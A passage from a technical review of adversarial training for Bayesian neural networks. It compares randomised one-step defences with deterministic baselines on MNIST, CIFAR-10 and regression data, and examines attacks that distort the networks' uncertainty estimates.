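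The attack may also have been weak. On MNIST, increasing the attack from one step to 50 lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 0.32 to 0.06. On CIFAR-10, the extra steps made almost no difference to any network, and the deterministic baseline scored 2 points higher under PGD than under a single step. PGD would behave like this if its steps were badly sized or its gradients were uninformative. The 6-point lead is weak evidence because a stronger attack could change the ranking of the two defences.

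Arce and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18. Under PGD, MIX scored 0.53 and the undefended network 0.32, while a BNN trained against a learned attack distribution scored 0.58. The deterministic baseline scored 0.05, but it had failed to train properly and reached a clean accuracy of only 0.41. Arce and colleagues describe it as unstable in a setup they had not optimised. Hou and Liu reached 84% clean accuracy with PGD training of the same architecture, so the failure is not typical of deterministic adversarial training. The experiment shows that MIX can train a larger network, but it gives little evidence of how MIX compares with a deterministic baseline that trained properly.

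### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Arce and colleagues also tested BNNs on regression, where the network predicts a number. These experiments isolate the effect of the noise better than the CIFAR-10 ones, because MIX has only one attack objective in regression, the squared error. MIX therefore uses the same kind of noisy one-step attack as OS50, with a clean share of 0.4.

The three datasets cover wine quality, building energy efficiency and California house prices. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE), a typical size of the prediction error, on clean inputs and under PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 2. Lower is better.

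| Model | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | California: clean | California: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.75 | 15.19 | 2.32 | 8.55 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Deterministic | 0.76 | 6.46 | 2.41 | 6.26 | 0.31 | 1.69 |
| MIX | 0.74 | 1.09 | 2.27 | 2.93 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| NN50 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 3.71 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

On the wine and energy data, MIX had much lower error under attack than the baseline, and slightly lower clean error. NN50, the half-clean model with a learned attacker, did about as well. These results are the best evidence that the MNIST result is not specific to images.

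The results on the California data are less encouraging. Under PGD, MIX had a slightly higher error than the undefended network. NN50 had a marginally lower one, but it made larger errors on clean inputs. Deterministic training nearly quadrupled the error under attack. A working defence should not do so much worse than no defence, so this baseline was probably badly trained too. That makes it harder to attribute the whole advantage on the other two datasets to the noise.

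### Training and prediction costs

Random attacks add little computing time to one-step adversarial training, because drawing the noise is fast. On MNIST, Arce and colleagues measured 4.69 milliseconds per minibatch for MIX and 2.48 for standard training, on a single A100 graphics processor. Most of the increase comes from computing the attacks, which a deterministic method also has to do. On the regression data, robust training was slightly faster than standard training, probably because the standard version was less optimised.

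Multi-step training needs about 17 times as many gradient computations as noisy one-step training if half of each batch is attacked with 50 steps. Noisy one-step training would therefore be attractive even if it only protected as well as a well-tuned multi-step method.

Prediction takes no longer than with any other BNN. Arce and colleagues also tried test-time purification, which infers the original image from the attacked one. It scored 0.81 under PGD on MNIST, but each prediction took over 1,000 times as long.

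## Are the network's uncertainty estimates protected too?

Randomised training only partly protects a BNN's probabilities. On MNIST, OS50, the BNN trained on batches that are half clean and half perturbed by noisy one-step attacks, has a much lower NLL under PGD than an undefended BNN, mostly because it makes fewer mistakes. It still assigns high probability to its wrong answers, and its probabilities on clean digits are worse than the undefended network's. In regression, too, much of the benefit comes from smaller errors.

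### Attacks on confidence

People who use a BNN often act on both its answer and its confidence, for example by sending uncertain cases to a human. An attacker can exploit this without changing any predicted label. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that approves only the applicants its model is most confident will repay. The paper's attack uses a signed gradient step to lower the confidence of correct predictions and raise that of wrong ones. If the step changes the predicted label, the attack tries a smaller one. Accuracy therefore stays the same, and a lender who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

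Such an attack can be smaller than an ordinary one because it doesn't have to push the input across the decision boundary. At the largest perturbation that Galil and El-Yaniv tested on an ImageNet classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong. The attack also worked on Monte Carlo dropout and on ensembles of networks. Its main limitation is that the attacker needs the true labels.

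An entropy attack doesn't need them. It follows the gradient of the entropy of the BNN's mean prediction,

$$H(x) = -\sum_{k} p(k \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \log p(k \mid x, \mathcal{D}),$$

which for ten classes runs from 0, when one label has all the probability, to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when all are equally likely. Suppose a BNN gives the correct digit a probability of 0.95 and splits the rest evenly, for an entropy of 0.31. An attack that lowers the 0.95 to 0.40 raises the entropy to 1.99, although the predicted digit is the same. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, call this an under-confidence attack, and note that it could overload a hospital with unnecessary tests. The opposite, an over-confidence attack, gets an input accepted that a person should have checked.

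### Attacks on the whole predictive distribution

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, let the attacker choose any target distribution $\pi(y)$ and look for the input whose prediction comes closest to it:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\{\pi(y)\,\|\,p(y \mid x', \mathcal{D})\}.$$

A uniform target makes the BNN as uncertain as possible, and a target with all its probability on one label makes it confident. In regression, the attacker could ask for the same mean with four times the variance. The gradient of this objective is

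$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}[\nabla_{x'}\, p(y \mid x', \theta)]}{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid \mathcal{D}}[p(y \mid x', \theta)]}\right].$$

For each $y$, this is the gradient of the mean prediction's loss, which Feng and colleagues also recommend. Estimating the numerator and denominator from a finite number of weight samples gives a biased ratio. Arce and colleagues remove the bias by writing the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus an infinite series of corrections, each of which is the change in the estimate when the number of samples doubles. At each step, the program picks terms of this series at random and divides each by its probability of being picked, so the estimate is correct on average. Large sample sizes are picked rarely enough to keep the expected amount of computation finite.

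Linear regression shows what an attacker can and can't change. If the noise in the data has a known variance $\sigma_y^2$, the predictive variance at $x'$ is

$$\sigma_y^2 + x'^{\top} \Lambda^{-1} x',$$

where $\Lambda^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance of the weights. The attacker has no influence on the first term but can raise the second by moving the input away from the training data. With 1,000 training points and two unrelated inputs, the second term was too small for this to matter. With only 10 points, or with 1,000 points whose two inputs had a correlation of 0.98, Arce and colleagues could raise the variance. Many observations therefore don't protect the uncertainty estimate if they leave some directions almost unexplored.

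They then attacked a small BNN that rates wines. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.7, the attack raised the predicted probability that a wine's quality exceeded 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9. On MNIST, a budget of 0.5 raised the entropy on digits so much that entropy hardly distinguished them from letters, which the BNN had never seen. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but the same budget still nearly removed the difference.

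Attackers don't always need full knowledge of the model. On the wine data, attackers who did not know the network's architecture were almost as effective as those who did. But in a synthetic regression problem, an attacker with a different training set and prior could not raise the variance at any attack budget. None of these models had a defence, so the results show what a defence would have to withstand.

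### NLL on MNIST

Arce and colleagues measured negative log-likelihood (NLL) in the same MNIST tests as accuracy, with perturbations limited to an $L_2$ norm of 2. Assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives an NLL of 2.30.

| Model | Clean | One step | 50-step PGD | PGD+ | Entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.12 | 6.95 | 16.33 | 3.02 | 0.41 |
| Deterministic, one step | 2.82 | 7.68 | 14.90 | 5.54 | 3.24 |
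| OS | 2.90 | 3.89 | 5.62 | 3.91 | 3.09 |
| OS50 | 0.37 | 1.70 | 3.56 | 1.65 | 0.81 |
| MIX | 0.22 | 1.25 | 2.88 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| NN | 9.24 | 9.83 | 10.70 | 9.72 | 9.37 |
| NN50 | 0.38 | 1.91 | 4.64 | 1.89 | 0.81 |

Under PGD, every model in the table did worse than a uniform guess, though OS50 did far better than the undefended and deterministic networks. Under the other three attacks, OS50, MIX and NN50 all beat the uniform guess. The deterministic method still did badly under PGD even after training against multi-step PGD, with an NLL of 15.49.

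NLL mixes accuracy with the quality of the probabilities. If a network has accuracy $a$, its NLL is

$$a\, c_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\, c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the average costs of right and wrong answers. When the network is right, the true digit has the highest of ten probabilities, which must be at least 0.1, so $c_{\text{right}}$ lies between 0 and 2.30. Combined with the accuracies under PGD, this gives limits for $c_{\text{wrong}}$. It was about 17 for both the undefended and the deterministic network, and between 6.1 and 10.8 for OS50.

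If each of OS50's wrong answers had also had an NLL of 17, its overall NLL would have been about 5.7. Fewer mistakes therefore explain roughly 10.6 of the 12.8 points by which it improved on the undefended network. The rest came from its mistakes being less confident, though they were still very confident. When OS50 was wrong, it typically gave the true digit a probability between 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 450.

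An NLL of 17 means that the network gave the true digit a probability of about 4 in 100 million. If the NLL is computed from the mean prediction of, say, ten weight samples, then none of the ten can have given the true digit a probability above about 4 in 10 million. The samples agree on the wrong answer, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

On clean digits, OS50 has three times the NLL of the undefended network, although both have an accuracy of 96%. The difference must come from the probabilities, but NLL doesn't show what is wrong with OS50's. A network would have an NLL of 0.37 if it gave every true digit a probability of 0.69, which is underconfident for a network with 96% accuracy. It would also have an NLL of 0.37 if it gave the true digit a probability of 1 when it was right and 1 in 10,000 in the other 4% of cases. Expected calibration error, which Arce and colleagues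 do not report, could separate these possibilities because it groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy.

Under the entropy attack, no defended model had a lower NLL than the undefended network. MIX, which was trained on a one-step version of this attack, came close, while OS50 and NN50 had NLLs about twice as high. But NLL is a poor measure of this attack, because a completely successful one produces a uniform prediction, which has an NLL of only 2.30, while a confident mistake can have an arbitrarily high NLL. The change in entropy would measure each network's resistance more directly.

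### Discarding the uncertain half

Arce and colleagues also tested whether the entropy was still useful for deciding which inputs to reject. They mixed equal numbers of MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing pictures, discarded the half of the inputs with the highest entropy, and measured accuracy on the rest. Any digit label is wrong for a clothing picture, so a good filter has to remove the clothing. For a network that classifies 96% of digits correctly, a perfect filter gives 96% accuracy and a random one gives 48%.

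The attacker tries to make the filter discard the digits and keep the clothing, the reverse of what it should do. A version of PGD+ causes wrong answers on the digits and raises the entropy so that the filter discards them, while an entropy attack on the clothing lowers the entropy so that the filter keeps it. MIX and NN50 had higher accuracy on the retained inputs than the two test-time purification methods at every budget. Arce and colleagues show the accuracies only as curves and say that the results otherwise largely matched those of the earlier tests.

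This is better evidence of useful uncertainty than NLL, because the test depends on how the network ranks its inputs. But it combines three effects, because the network has to classify the attacked digits correctly, keep their entropy low and keep the entropy of the clothing high. Training used only digits, so there is less reason to expect the third. Testing each attack separately would show whether these networks still recognise inputs as unfamiliar under attack or mainly stay confident about digits.

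### Can deterministic training protect uncertainty?

Ledda and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial training protects uncertainty estimates without a special defence. They measure the "uncertainty span", the range of entropies that an attacker can produce from one input within the budget. According to their analysis, adversarial training makes a network less confident and narrows this span. They tested the claim on published robust models for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and report that it held.

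On MNIST, Arce and colleagues found the opposite. Under entropy attacks, their deterministic network had lower accuracy and higher NLL than the undefended one at every budget. This probably reflects their weak baseline, whose clean NLL was already worse than a uniform guess. But the models Ledda and colleagues tested were not BNNs, so their results don't cover uncertainty that comes from disagreement between weight samples. A narrow span also isn't enough by itself, since a network that always predicts a uniform distribution has a span of zero.

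The CIFAR-10 results of Arce and colleagues fit the claim better. Under the entropy attack, NLL was 1.38 for the undefended network, 0.61 for the deterministic one and 0.52 for MIX. Under PGD, the figures were 1.51, 0.73 and 0.62. MIX's lead over deterministic training under PGD could come entirely from its higher accuracy, 79% against 73%. The doubts about the strength of these attacks apply to the NLL figures too.

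### Uncertainty in regression

For a regression network that predicts a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, the NLL of a true value $y$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi s^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

An error therefore raises the NLL sharply if it is large compared with the network's predicted uncertainty. NLL can be negative here because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1. The table gives the NLLs corresponding to the prediction errors in the previous section, again with an $L_2$ budget of 2.

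| Model | Wine: clean | Wine: PGD | Energy: clean | Energy: PGD | California: clean | California: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 1.16 | 149.05 | 0.64 | 160.89 | −0.15 | 1.96 |
| Deterministic | 1.15 | 22.88 | 1.33 | 13.09 | 0.44 | 3.67 |
| MIX | 1.12 | 1.77 | 1.50 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 1.73 |
| NN50 | 1.22 | 1.34 | 1.75 | 3.48 | 0.33 | 0.56 |

On the wine data, PGD raised the undefended network's RMSE from 0.75 to 15.19. A constant $s$ of 0.88 reproduces the network's NLL almost exactly, on clean inputs and under attack. Its predicted uncertainty therefore apparently stayed below one quality point while its predictions were off by about 15. If $s$ had grown to match the errors, the NLL under attack would have been 4.1 instead of 149.

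MIX had an RMSE of only 1.09 under attack, and a constant $s$ of 0.74 fits its NLLs fairly well (1.12 on clean inputs and 1.70 under PGD). So its predicted uncertainty apparently did not change under attack either. Its NLL stayed low because its predictions stayed close to the truth.

On clean inputs from the energy data, MIX and NN50 had slightly lower RMSE than the undefended network, but their NLL was higher (worse) by 0.86 and 1.11 respectively. A difference of 0.86 means MIX typically assigned the true value less than half the probability density that the undefended network did.

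On the California data, deterministic training had a higher RMSE and NLL than the undefended network under all four attacks. Under PGD+, its RMSE was 3.82 and its NLL 14.01, compared with 0.76 and 4.96 for the undefended network. MIX made slightly larger errors than the undefended network on clean inputs and under three of the four attacks, but had a lower NLL under all four. A slightly wider predicted uncertainty would explain the lower NLL, since it reduces the penalty for errors of the same size.

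NN50 had the lowest NLL under every attack on these data (0.70 even under PGD+), but it made larger errors on clean inputs.
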